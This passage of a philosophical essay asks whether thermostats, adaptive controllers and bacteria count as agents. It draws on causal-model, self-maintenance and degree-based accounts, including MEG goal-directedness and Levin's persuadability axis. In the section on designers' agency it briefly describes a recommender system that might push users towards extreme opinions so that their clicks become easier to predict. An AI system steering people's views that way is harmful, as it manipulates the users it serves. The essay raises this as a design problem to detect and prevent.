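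Suppose it is 20°C outside, the room is at 19.5°C and k starts at zero. If a positive u heats the room, the temperature rises steadily to 20°C and k settles at about 0.86. If somebody has connected the heat pump backwards, the controller at first makes the room colder, and after about an hour it is at 19.1°C. By then k has reached about 1.57, where the cosine becomes negative, so the controller reverses its output. The room is back at almost exactly 20°C within two hours, and k settles at about 2.13. Because k can never decrease, constant sensor noise would keep raising it until the controller switched away from a correct setting.

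One can accept these machines as minimal agents because they find out whether their actions raise or lower the quantity they control, which the thermostat and the predictive controller with a fixed model cannot do. A person using an unfamiliar shower does much the same, turning the tap one way and then the other if the water gets colder. But the controller consists of only two equations, and the direction of its effect is the only fact about the world it can discover. Someone who thinks a thermostat is obviously too simple to be an agent seems unlikely to change their mind because of one additional stored number.

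A strict reading of the procedure in *Discovering Agents* might exclude both machines. Suppose the wires to the heat pump come loose and a cold spell cools the room to 15°C. The coin-tossing thermostat keeps changing its rule, and Nussbaum's controller keeps raising k. Their rules still respond to the weather when their outputs have no effect, so they fail the third step. But a hungry rat may also keep trying different actions when none of them brings food. If the rat is still an agent, the third step is too strict, and a looser version would include the machines again.

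### What counts as the policy

An engineer could object that Nussbaum's controller never changes its policy, because its two equations stay the same. The policy changes as the controller learns if k is a setting, but if k is part of the controller's memory, only the memory changes. The opening section formally defines a policy as a function from the whole history to the next action, which supports treating k as memory. On that definition, even a person's policy might never change, because everything they learn becomes part of the history.

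Abel and colleagues quote a 1963 paper by the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who held that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so one should ask what it adapts to. They also cite a theorem that any policy can count as adaptive or non-adaptive, depending on which changes in behaviour one considers meaningful.

Even the on-off thermostat can seem adaptive if we describe its one bit of memory as selecting between two policies, "stay on until 21°C" and "stay off until 19°C". Under this description, it changes its policy several times a day, and reversing the heater affects these changes because the thermostat gets stuck in the first policy. The third step of the procedure rules out this description, because the bit would still follow the weather with the heater disconnected. But that step also excludes the homeostat, so anyone who relaxes it to include the homeostat needs another reason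 to exclude the thermostat.

In the forum discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, who worked on the paper, agreed that the method needs a division between object-level and mechanism variables, but said that repeated trials provide a natural division, since the policy can depend on what happened in earlier trials.

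This helps only if it is clear how long a trial lasts. If a trial is a whole night, Nussbaum's controller finds the heat pump's direction within a single trial, and an observer could treat the whole process as one fixed policy. If a trial is a minute, the policy changes between trials. People are also hard to fit into this scheme because, as Roman Leventov pointed out in a comment on *Discovering Agents*, someone who reflects on their plans can change their policy after a single event.

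### Whether the agency belongs to the designers

If the process that created a system counts when judging whether it is an agent, a thermostat seems to get its agency from its designers. Everitt largely accepted this in the discussion of *Discovering Agents*, and compared the thermostat to a spinal reflex, which reflects what evolution selected. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. In his view, people qualify because they can adapt to new surroundings without evolving again, while an ant probably doesn't quite qualify.

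Leventov also objected that most readers think of agents as physical things, so "a thermostat with its creation process" is a strange candidate. One could reply that a company is also spread over many people and years, and we still say it acts. But a company usually keeps making decisions, while a thermostat's designers may have retired before anyone reversed the heater.

A harder problem is that a thermometer passes in the same way. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* describes a designer who draws a blueprint, which determines the thermometer, which determines whether its readings are correct. If a model includes all three, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer as the decision and correct readings as its goal, because its makers would have produced a different thermometer for a different temperature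 scale. The bottle cap from the previous section would probably pass too, because whoever chose it would have picked another shape for a wider bottle. Once the creation process counts, the thermostat's sensing and switching no longer distinguish it from other designed objects.

The wider test is still useful for finding out what a whole process steers, though it doesn't require us to call the finished product an agent. The paper's example is a system that recommends online content, which might push people towards extreme opinions because these make their clicks easier to predict. A designer might try to prevent this by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. But if engineers build that model from past clicks, a change in how content influences people's opinions would change the model, and therefore the recommendations, so the system would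 still adapt to its influence on people's opinions.

### Being told and finding out

The comparison between people and thermostats also seems unfair. *Discovering Agents* classes people as agents because they would usually adapt if someone suitably informed them of a change, which is easy to do in ordinary language. But nobody informs the thermostat, and a person who did not know about the cooler might also leave it running for an hour.

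The comparison would be fairer if both were informed. Many thermostats have a switch marked "heat" and "cool", which reverses the rule. An installer who sets it to "cool" has, in a sense, told the thermostat what its signal does. The thermostat then leaves the cooler off in cold weather, so the example room settles at 0°C instead of falling toward −25°C. Only a thermostat with this switch adapts when informed, but it would be odd if the switch made it an agent.

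Alternatively, one could inform neither and require both to discover the change from its effects. The heat-cool switch would not help then, while Nussbaum's controller would still pass. But a test that allows only trial and error would ignore much of what people can do, because they also adapt to things they have never experienced. A householder who hears that the new stove is a fire risk can stop using it before it causes a fire.

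A better way to separate the cases is by how many kinds of change a system can handle. The maker of the heat-cool switch foresaw one alternative and stored a response to it. A person can work out what to do without such preparation if someone tells her that the switch controls the neighbour's heater, or that the thermometer is in Fahrenheit. Nussbaum's controller can cope with a reversed heat pump, but if its output went to the neighbour's heat pump, it would keep adjusting k while the house next door alternately became too hot and too cold.

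## Goals of the system's own as the dividing line

Nussbaum's controller can determine which way its heat pump works, but it is no better off in a room at 20°C than in one at 10°C. The temperature matters only to the people in the house. Some philosophers and biologists think this is why a thermostat is not an agent. In their view, an agent must have goals of its own, which requires that something be at stake for the agent itself.

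### Three conditions for minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, propose three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the boundary.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its own activity.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates this activity by norms, or goals, that arise from its own organisation.

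The table gives four of their examples and adds the thermostat.

| System | Individual | Source of the activity | Norms of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | yes | no | yes | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | yes | yes | yes | yes |
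| On-off thermostat | no | arguably | no | no |

The thermostat fails the first condition because people decide what belongs to it. Barandiaran and colleagues make the same point about a clock, whose parts hold together mechanically but form a clock only for somebody who wants to tell the time. A living cell, by contrast, keeps rebuilding its own membrane. They add that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another observer, and so on endlessly. This shows only that some agents must mark themselves off. The regress could end with a person who does so, and a thermostat whose boundary she drew could still be an agent.

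It is harder to say what makes a system the source of its activity. It cannot be supplying the energy, because a gliding bird acts although the wind carries it. It cannot be a statistical measure of influence either, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move through the air in nearly the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues instead appeal to modulation, in which a system changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. Write S for the state of the system, E for the state of its environment and p for one of these conditions:

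- dS/dt = F(S, E), given p
- dE/dt = G(S, E), given p
- Δp = H(S), at certain times

The first two equations treat the system and its environment alike. The third is one-sided, because only the system's state changes p. When the diver pushes off, for example, her muscles change the situation from standing on rock to falling freely. The thermostat seems to meet this condition, since its state turns the furnace on and off, which changes how the room's temperature develops. But one could treat the furnace's setting as another variable in the first two equations, which would remove the one-sidedness. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that how to model the system is often the modeller's choice.

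The condition about norms counts most clearly against the thermostat. A norm is a standard that a system can fail to meet, unlike the law of gravity, which a planet cannot fail to obey. When the dial is at 20°C and the room is at 15°C, the thermostat fails by the householder's standard. If she turns the dial down to 15°C, the thermostat succeeds, though it works no better than before. Nobody could redefine starvation as success for a bacterium, because the processes that make it up stop without food. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only meets norms imposed from outside is not a model of agency.

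They then describe an organisation that would meet all three conditions:

1. It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others and enables at least one of the others. Any of them would run down alone.
2. The network needs certain conditions in its environment to continue.
3. The system changes its exchanges with the environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going.

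A living cell is the clearest example, but the processes may also be patterns of brain activity or habits, so an agent need not be alive. The thermostat has no such network. Its metal strip would still bend with the temperature after years in a drawer, and running the furnace does nothing to preserve the strip.

### Regulation without self-maintenance

On a stricter view, which Barandiaran and colleagues attribute to Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno (2000), minimal autonomous agents are chemical systems that maintain themselves by actively controlling the conditions at their boundaries. Their example is a cell that pumps ions out through its membrane. Like a thermostat, the cell keeps a quantity within limits. But the cell's own chemistry builds and powers the pump, and that chemistry would fail if the ion concentrations moved too far outside those limits.

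In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) criticise accounts that treat any system that returns to a preferred state as an agent. They call this standard "too permissive" because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all show stable or recurrent behaviour. A cell maintains itself and also changes its behaviour when conditions change, whereas a flame and a thermostat each do only one of these. A candle flame maintains itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does not change its behaviour when the wax runs low. A thermostat changes its behaviour when the room cools, but this does not maintain the thermostat.

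López-Díaz and Gershenson class Barandiaran and colleagues' account as permissive, which seems unfair, since that account excludes norms imposed from outside. The two papers differ more over what a system must produce. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that a thermostat may form a loop, but that an autonomous system must also make and maintain the parts that keep the loop going, as a cell makes its own enzymes. For agency, they also require the system to use its present state and traces of its past to prepare for what may come. The example room's predictive controller prepares for cold nights but makes none of its own parts. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not rule out a synthetic agent, although they think nobody can build one yet.

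### How E. coli swims up a gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good test case because biologists know its control system in detail. It swims by rotating its flagella, which are long helical filaments. It runs roughly straight ahead when they turn counter-clockwise, and tumbles to face a random new direction when some of them turn clockwise. *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025) gives average durations of one second for a run and a tenth of a second for a tumble. The bacterium tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is rising, so its runs in good directions last longer, but it does not steer towards food.

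Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, describe the pathway, which works like this:

1. Attractant molecules bind to receptors in the membrane and lower the activity of an enzyme called CheA.
2. CheA then activates less of a messenger protein, CheY, which makes the motors reverse. The bacterium keeps running.
3. CheA also activates less of another enzyme, CheB, which removes methyl groups from the receptors. A third enzyme, CheR, keeps adding them, so their number grows.
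4. The extra methyl groups bring CheA's activity back to its earlier level. The bacterium again tumbles as often as before, although the attractant is still there.

Biologists call this return to the earlier level perfect adaptation. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that a leading model of the pathway has integral feedback. They also argued that adaptation can stay exact despite large variations in the cell's proteins only if the pathway has some form of integral feedback. The example room's proportional-integral controller similarly returns the room to 20°C after a builder removes some insulation.

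A simplified version with invented units shows how the loop works. Let L be the concentration of attractant, m the methylation of the receptors, and a the activity of CheA, which has a resting level of 1:

- a = m − L
- dm/dt = k(1 − a)

The second equation makes m a running total of past errors. If L jumps from 2 to 2.5, a falls from 1 to 0.5, then returns to 1 as m rises from 3 to 3.5. If L instead rises steadily by 0.3 units a second and k is 1 per second, a settles at 0.7 until the rise ends. The activity therefore indicates how fast the concentration is changing. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes this as a differentiator combined with a filter that smooths noise.

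The bacterium and the room controller both use integral feedback, but they hold different kinds of quantity steady. The controller heats the room to keep its temperature reading steady as the weather changes, while the bacterium changes its own receptors to keep CheA's activity steady as the attractant concentration changes. The bacterium's loop stores no target amount of food. The bacterium moves towards food because it keeps swimming while the correction is under way.

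An engineer could copy this too, by building a robot that drove straight ahead while its thermometer was rising and otherwise turned at random. The robot would tend to find the warmest part of a warehouse. Bacteria also use more elaborate control structures familiar to engineers. Hamadeh and colleagues compared four possible feedback arrangements in *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, a bacterium with two clusters of receptors. They ruled out three by deleting particular proteins and measuring how the flagella responded. The fourth resembles cascade control, in which a slow controller sets the target for a faster loop, as in the Indiana house.

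Control structure alone therefore cannot make the bacterium an agent while excluding the room controller and the robot. Those who require search for agency would deny that the bacterium is an agent. Otherwise, something else must distinguish it from the other two, and on the self-maintenance view that is what the control is for. The bacterium's swimming brings in the food from which it rebuilds itself, including its receptors and flagella, while the heater's warmth does not rebuild the controller.

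### Swimming towards useless chemicals

Experiments by the biologist Julius Adler in 1969 make *E. coli* a less straightforward example. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reports that Adler found some chemicals that attract the bacterium although it cannot metabolise them, and others that do not attract it although it metabolises them extensively. He concluded that a chemical's benefit to the bacterium's metabolism is neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction. On this evidence, the receptors guide the swimming whether or not it leads to anything useful, much as a thermostat responds to its sensor even when a candle is heating the sensor.

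On the self-maintenance view, the two cases still differ. When a bacterium swims after a useless chemical, it wastes time and energy that it needs to stay alive, so it fails by a standard of its own. When a candle warms a thermostat and keeps the heating off, the room gets cold, but only the householder is worse off.

Later studies also found that metabolism does affect some of *E. coli*'s swimming. For example, oxygen attracts the bacterium only if the bacterium can use it chemically. The only bacterium in Barandiaran and colleagues' table is one whose swimming depends on its metabolism, so the table does not show whether the kind that Adler described would be an agent. Their full definition seems more lenient, because swimming that usually leads to food helps maintain the cell even if metabolism does not guide it.

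Egbert and colleagues also simulated a bacterium with no separate sensors. Its metabolism makes a substance that helps produce more of itself, and the more of it there is, the more likely the bacterium is to tumble. The bacterium therefore stays roughly in place where its metabolism is doing well and swims away from places where it is doing badly. The quantity that controls its behaviour is also the one its survival depends on. No ordinary thermostat works like this, but someone could try to build one that does.

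### A thermostat that keeps itself running

Suppose a battery-powered thermostat in a mountain hut turns on a gas heater at 5°C, and its battery fails below −20°C. Heating the hut also keeps the thermostat working, which may seem like a goal of its own, but its rule doesn't take the battery into account. If someone set the dial to −30°C, the heater would stay off even when the hut was cold enough for the battery to fail.

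A more elaborate version is harder to exclude. Many gas heaters have a pilot flame that warms a thermocouple, a device that turns heat into electric current. The current holds the gas valve open, so the valve closes if the flame goes out. Suppose the current also charges the thermostat's battery, and the valve closes unless the thermostat keeps sending a signal. The flame then depends on the gas, the gas on the signal, the signal on the battery, and the battery on the flame. Each process would eventually stop without the others. In cold weather, the thermostat runs the main burner for longer, which also keeps the battery from freezing. Read literally, Barandiaran and colleagues' definition seems to count this system as an agent.

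Barandiaran and colleagues could accept the heater as an agent, since they do not require agents to be alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson would exclude it because it does not make its own valve or thermocouple. Barandiaran and colleagues cannot easily use that reason, because they allow a network of habits to count, and habits do not make physical parts either. A critic could also ask why agency should depend on who makes the parts. A woman with a pacemaker that her body cannot repair is no less an agent, although her body still maintains nearly everything else.

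Barandiaran and colleagues could also reply that the system as a whole must do the regulating, as they suggest in a footnote. A component that applies a fixed norm regardless of the rest of the system's state acts like an outside constraint. The rule "turn on at 5°C" is such a norm, so this requirement would exclude the heater. But it would also seem to exclude a spinal reflex and the swimming that Adler described. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of reflexes open.

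### Self-destructive and inherited goals

Organisms sometimes act against their own survival, as when people smoke or go on hunger strike. A hunger striker may be acting with unusual determination, yet she seems to be malfunctioning if an agent's norms come only from its need to stay alive.

Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this result by allowing norms that maintain something other than the body. A smoker's habit can keep itself going because each cigarette strengthens it, and a hunger striker may be preserving a way of life that matters more to her than her health. But this makes the threshold less definite, since almost any persistent pattern might seem to maintain itself. The thermostat's heating cycle also repeats, with each warm spell leading to a cool one. One difference is that a habit fades without practice, whereas repeating the heating cycle does nothing to maintain the thermostat's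 rule, which is the same in autumn even if the thermostat has been off all summer.

Another objection is that the bacterium's goals are no more its own than the thermostat's. Evolution determined which chemicals the bacterium's receptors respond to, just as a designer determined how the thermostat responds to cold. If the designer's role makes the thermostat's goal external, evolution's role should make the bacterium's goals external too.

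Defenders can reply that a norm belongs to a system because the system depends on meeting it, wherever the norm came from. If engineers built an exact copy of *E. coli*, the copy would starve without food, as a natural one would. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly accept that people take many norms from society and make them their own.

Thermostats arguably depend on performing well too, because householders throw away those that do not. But the householder maintains the thermostat, whereas a cow digests her own food and heals her own wounds, even if a farmer keeps her for her high milk yield. This distinction again relies on self-maintenance, so it is only as strong as the case for requiring self-maintenance.

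### Whether the conditions depend on the observer

Abel and colleagues object that one can apply such conditions only after making choices that the system itself does not settle. They divide normativity into having a goal and adapting one's outputs to pursue it, which gives four conditions, each with its own choice. They call the four choices together a reference frame. For the thermostat, the choices might look like this:

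| Condition | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | the wall unit alone | the wall unit and the furnace |
| Source of action | a causal model that starts with the thermostat's signal | one that also includes the person who set the dial |
| Goal | any goal that fits the behaviour | only a goal that helps to explain it |
| Adaptation | any change in output counts | only a change in the rule counts |

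A hypothetical broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C illustrates the choice of goal. An observer could say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20°C.

This is a strong objection to accounts that infer goals from behaviour alone. It is weaker against Barandiaran and colleagues, who look at how a system is organised. They would ask whether holding the room at 20°C helps maintain the processes that make up the thermostat. It does not for either the broken thermostat or an ordinary working one, whatever goal an observer ascribes to them.

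They also propose a criterion for drawing the boundary, which is to include the processes that depend on one another. Abel and colleagues show that people can draw other boundaries, but not that this criterion is arbitrary. The people in a house replace the thermostat's battery and it keeps them warm, so together they might form a network that maintains itself. In that case, the agent would be the household, with the thermostat as one of its parts.

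In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl also tries to find boundaries without relying on an observer's preferences. He proposes that something is an entity if each of its parts makes all the others more probable. Half a bacterium is much rarer than a whole one, so finding one half makes the other likely. The same seems true of a thermostat, and Biehl notes that soap bubbles also qualify. His criterion could therefore give the thermostat an objective boundary without making it an agent.

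Some choices remain, such as whether to treat the furnace's setting as a condition that the thermostat changes or as just another variable. The period of observation also matters, because a bacterium may replace few of its parts over a few seconds and so look as fixed as a thermostat. López-Díaz and Gershenson address this in their theory by considering how long each part lasts and whether the system replaces it before it fails.

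A threshold that depends on a frame can still be useful. Speed limits work, even though a car's speed depends on a frame of reference, because everyone measures speed relative to the road. People who disagree about agency have no agreed frame. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave open how to define a frame formally and how to choose one.

The choice between the two versions of the self-maintenance requirement matters more for the self-powered heater in the hut than for the ordinary thermostat, which meets neither. The heater meets the requirement if a loop of mutually dependent processes is enough, but not if a system must also make its own parts. Examining the heater more closely would not settle which version agency requires.

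## Agency as a matter of degree

The self-powered heater in the hut, Nussbaum's controller and the predictive controller that looks up saved plans each lie close to some proposed boundary of agency. One explanation is that there is no boundary. On this view, a thermostat has a little agency and a dog has much more, and it is a mistake to ask which of them is really an agent. The view needs a scale, but its defenders disagree about what the scale measures. It could be a single quantity, like weight, or a series of levels, each of which adds a new kind of ability. It could also be a profile of separate dimensions, like the height, weight and blood pressure in a medical record, which are not combined into one number.

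### Goal-directedness as one quantity

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from Dennett's idea that one may ascribe a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. Orseau and colleagues' method also gives a number, but that number is the probability that a system is an agent, not the degree to which it is one.

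The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose which variable to treat as the system's decision, and a utility function that says how good each outcome would be.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies predict how more and less competent systems with that goal would behave, while assuming as little else about them as possible.
3. Take the policy that best predicts what the system does, and compare it with chance.

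If p is the probability that this policy gives to the system's actual choice, and n is the number of options, each decision contributes on average:

log p − log(1/n)

Suppose a room is equally likely to be at 19°C or 21°C, and that it warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if the heater is off. A thermostat with the goal of 20°C turns the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C. The best prediction gives the thermostat's choice a probability of 1, while chance gives it one half, so the score is log 2, or one bit. If a fault makes the thermostat choose the wrong setting one time in five, the score falls to 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues get the same result for a mouse that goes towards its cheese four times in five.

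They also prove that a decision with n options can contribute at most log n. A system reaches this limit if its policy is the only optimal one for the goal. An on-off thermostat therefore cannot score more than one bit per decision, and the one in this example reaches that limit. A heater with 101 settings, from 0 to 100 per cent, would raise the limit to 6.7 bits.

A switching band lowers the thermostat's score. The toy thermostat used earlier to illustrate Virgo and colleagues' proof cycles through 19°C, 20°C, 21°C and 20°C. If the goal is to stay between 19°C and 21°C, then at 20°C both settings lead to an acceptable temperature. Knowing the goal does not help predict which setting the thermostat will use there, so those decisions add nothing to the score, and the average is half a bit.

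The total also depends on how finely an observer divides up time. The limit for an eight-hour night is 8 bits with one decision an hour and 480 bits with one decision a minute. MacDermott and colleagues explain that MEG measures the evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, and a larger problem gives more opportunity to see that evidence. A low score therefore does not show that a system has little goal-directedness, because the system may only have had little opportunity to display it.

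They illustrated this with a simulated agent on a grid of 40 squares, where wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. When they made its policy more random, the score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four in each of two directions. The score for the official goal fell, because more policies would now reach it. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those.

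Under MEG, a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so the thermostat with cut wires has no goal-directedness towards the room's temperature. Kagan and colleagues would object to treating this as a measure of agency, because they hold that a brain keeps its full capacity for agency even when the body cannot carry out the intended actions.

More strangely, a thermostat wired backwards scores a full bit, because its choices are just as predictable as before. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, but note that such policies could be given a negative score instead. A heater that never turns off scores zero for the goal of keeping the room at 20°C. But if the observer may choose whichever temperature goal fits best, the heater scores a full bit, the same as the working thermostat, because its behavior fits the goal of making the room as warm as possible.

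The measure also cannot show that a thermostat's goal is comfort rather than temperature. If the heater affects the occupants' comfort only through the air temperature, a theorem in the paper implies that the thermostat must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards temperature as towards comfort.

Later work has applied measures of goal-directedness to language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that success at a task may reveal more about capability than about goal-directedness, so it measures how far a model uses the capabilities it has. Most of the models it tested fell short of full goal-directedness. By that standard, a thermostat might score higher than these models, because it always uses its only capability when the room is cold. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*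 (2026) compared an agent's moves on a grid with the best possible moves. The agent made more mistakes when the grid was larger, there were more obstacles or the goal was further away. Capability and goal-directedness are hard to separate here, because an agent could make more mistakes on a harder grid without being any less goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that a formal measure can easily resolve such ambiguities.

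### Levels of agency

In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello distinguishes four types of agency among the ancestors of humans, rather than using a single quantity. In his scheme, early vertebrates were goal-directed agents, early mammals were intentional agents, early apes were rational agents, and early humans had shared agency. He describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their behaviour is working.

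In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) calls types of agency "qualitatively distinct" and increasingly complex. On this view, a mammal's agency differs from that of other vertebrates in kind as well as degree.

A thermostat seems to fall below the lowest of Tomasello's types of agency. It has a goal state, a sensor and a way to reduce the difference between the goal and the sensor's reading, but it makes no informed decision about how to reach its goal. emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, a blog post about Tomasello's book, uses a thermostat to explain feedback control, but it also describes Tomasello's feedback control as a psychological mechanism in the brain and a product of evolution, which would exclude the thermostat for other reasons. Tomasello's levels begin above a threshold that some living things also fail to reach, since OpenEvo's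 *Tomasello's Feedback Control Model for understanding the evolution of agency* lists "non-agentive" actors before goal-directed agents.

Biologists who also divide agency into levels draw the boundaries in different places. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that Tomasello starts with reptiles, although many fish and some invertebrates have sophisticated behaviour. Its own scheme starts with life. Tomasello's goal-directed and intentional agents both overlap with its fourth level, and his rational agents overlap with its fourth and fifth. If levels marked sharp differences in nature, we would expect the two schemes to agree more closely.

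The biologist Michael Levin does give the thermostat a place. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, orders systems along an "axis of persuadability" by the most efficient way to change what they do. He marks four points on it:

| Class | Example | How to change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | mechanical clock | rebuild or rewire it |
| B | simple homeostatic circuit | change its setpoint |
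| C | animal | train it with signals, rewards and punishments |
| D | human being | give it a good argument |

The thermostat belongs in class B. To change how a clock behaves, someone has to understand its parts. A householder who wants a warmer room has to know how to turn the thermostat's dial, but not how the thermostat brings about the change. An animal trainer needs to know even less about how the animal works, because the animal adjusts its own goals in response to rewards.

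Levin treats a system's position on the axis as an empirical question. Someone who places it too low wastes effort on details, and someone who places it too high is "attributing hopes and dreams to thermostats" without predicting or controlling them any better. The axis is more practical than MEG, but it measures how people can influence a system, which may not be the same as how much agency the system has. A person too stubborn to be moved by any argument is no less an agent. Levin could reply that the axis concerns what that kind of mind can respond to, not whether it gives way on a particular occasion.

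### Profiles with a threshold

A profile of several abilities avoids having to choose one as the measure of agency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper mainly about AI assistants, gives each system an "agency signature" made up of many elements. Each element scores 1 if the system has it fully, one half if it has it partly, and 0 if it lacks it. A system's baseline coverage is its average score on the nine elements that form a shared baseline.

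An ordinary thermostat has a baseline coverage of 22 per cent. It gets half a point for feedback and revision because it senses the results of its own switching but never changes how it will respond next time. It gets no points for deciding whether or when to act, because a preset threshold determines both.

Under the paper's minimum standard, an agent must also have at least part of each of five elements: standing intent, perception of its situation, appraisal of significance, selection within constraints, and feedback with revision. The thermostat fails on appraisal. To appraise, a system must evaluate its current input against something else it keeps or predicts, and must weigh how much the situation matters instead of applying a fixed test. Storing the setpoint is not enough, so the thermostat is a "delegated system", not a delegated agent.

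A scheme can consistently combine grades with a threshold, just as hotels have star ratings although a tent has none. The threshold in this scheme depends on which features a system has rather than on its total score, so a higher score does not always bring a system closer to being an agent. A stateless chatbot has 33 per cent coverage and fails, while a chat assistant with memory and tools has 39 per cent and passes, because it gains partial appraisal. A system built only on the principles of mixed-initiative interaction, a field that studies when software should interrupt its users, would have 61 per cent and still fail, because it would lack constrained selection.

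The percentages also depend on giving every element equal weight. A scheduled rule, such as turning on the heating at six every morning, gets 22 per cent, the same as the thermostat, although it has no feedback. If feedback counted double, the thermostat would get 25 per cent and the scheduled rule 20. Someone who thinks agency begins with feedback would prefer the second weighting, but that choice can't be justified from the scores alone.

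The example room's predictive controller would probably meet the minimum. It predicts the results of different heater settings, compares them by how far they would take the room from 20°C, and chooses among the settings its heater allows. If so, it would count as a delegated agent, but with very few of the features that the paper looks for in an assistant.

### Whether the scales agree

If agency is one quantity, different ways of measuring it should rank systems in roughly the same order, as a spring balance and a pair of scales do with weights. The table applies three of the proposals to a marble in a bowl and three controllers. One controller is the on-off thermostat from the discussion of Dretske that learns from people's button presses when to heat. Another, the predictive controller, has 101 heater settings.

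| System | Highest possible MEG per decision | Levin's class | Meets the five-element minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | 1 bit, if left and right count as options | A | no |
| On-off thermostat | 1 bit | B | no |
| Thermostat trained by button presses | 1 bit | C | probably not |
| Predictive controller with a fixed model | 6.7 bits | B | probably |

The trained thermostat ranks above the predictive controller on Levin's axis because people can change its behaviour by rewarding it, whereas they have to edit the predictive controller's settings. The predictive controller ranks higher on the other two measures because it has more options and compares predicted results, while the trained thermostat still only compares a reading with a learned threshold. The proposals therefore seem to measure different things. This favours the profile, which can record that each controller has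 something the other lacks. But a profile does not give an overall amount of agency until somebody decides how to weight the measures.

The marble moves toward the bottom whether it is to the left or the right of it. If an observer treats the direction of movement as a decision and being near the bottom as the goal, the marble always takes the better of two options, so it scores a full bit, like the thermostat. The observer could instead say that the marble has no options, which makes the limit log 1, or zero, but that means deciding that the marble is not a candidate for agency before measuring anything.

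Other versions of the degree view also have trouble denying a rock any agency at all. *The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes "wantlike" behaviour as robust, dynamic steering towards a destination, and says that rocks do little of this. An object that rolled down a mountain and kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines would do more. *Mind Everywhere*, a later statement of Levin's framework, says that the lowest forms of intelligence need only persistence and plasticity in promoting a goal. Those are Nagel's two signs of goal-directedness, and the marble shows both.

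A defender of the view that agency comes in degrees can accept that a marble has a tiny amount of it, just as an object barely above absolute zero has a tiny amount of heat. This is consistent, but it leaves no reason to single out thermostats. The defender can instead say that any degree of agency requires a sensor or a changeable setpoint. A rock then has no agency, but the view now includes a sharp line between things that have some agency and things that have none.

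### What a continuous series proves

Arguments that agency has no sharp boundary often start from a series of small changes, such as the steps by which Dennett enriched his thermostat. Levin appeals to two such series. Evolution led gradually from single cells to people, and bioengineers can combine living and artificial parts to build something between almost any two kinds of system. He concludes that no bright line separates true cognition from "just physics".

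Philosophers have long known an argument of this form as the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Applied to the thermostat, it runs:

1. An on-off thermostat is not an agent.
2. If a controller is not an agent, one small addition does not make it an agent.
3. A long enough series of small additions leads from the thermostat to a machine that can do everything a person can.
4. That machine is therefore not an agent.

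The argument can also start with a person, who is an agent, and take away one small ability at a time until only a thermostat is left. It then leads to the conclusion that the thermostat is an agent. Since the same reasoning supports both conclusions, it must contain a mistake, most likely in the second premise.

That premise can be false even if no single step is the obvious place where agency begins. Nobody can name the minute at which night falls, but midnight is night and two in the afternoon is not. A continuous series therefore shows at most that the border of agency is vague, not that everything outside it has a little agency. Two in the afternoon is not slightly night, and a thermostat could likewise be well outside the border and have no agency at all.

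Some series contain a sharp change even though every step is small, but that doesn't settle whether the change matters. Suppose an engineer adds integral action to the example room's proportional controller, which leaves the room at 19.23°C, and raises the integral gain very slowly from zero. The error is permanent when the gain is exactly zero, but any small positive gain eventually removes it. At a gain of 0.01 per hour, however, removing 63 per cent of the error takes about four days, so a householder might barely notice the difference in an ordinary week.

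A threshold can also allow for some vagueness. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* suggests that when a system's classification depends on a barely present element, the assessor should mark that element as critical and also report the alternative classification. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* accepts that abilities form a spectrum and are difficult to divide strictly, but says it is still important not to lump everything together.

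### Agents as a cluster

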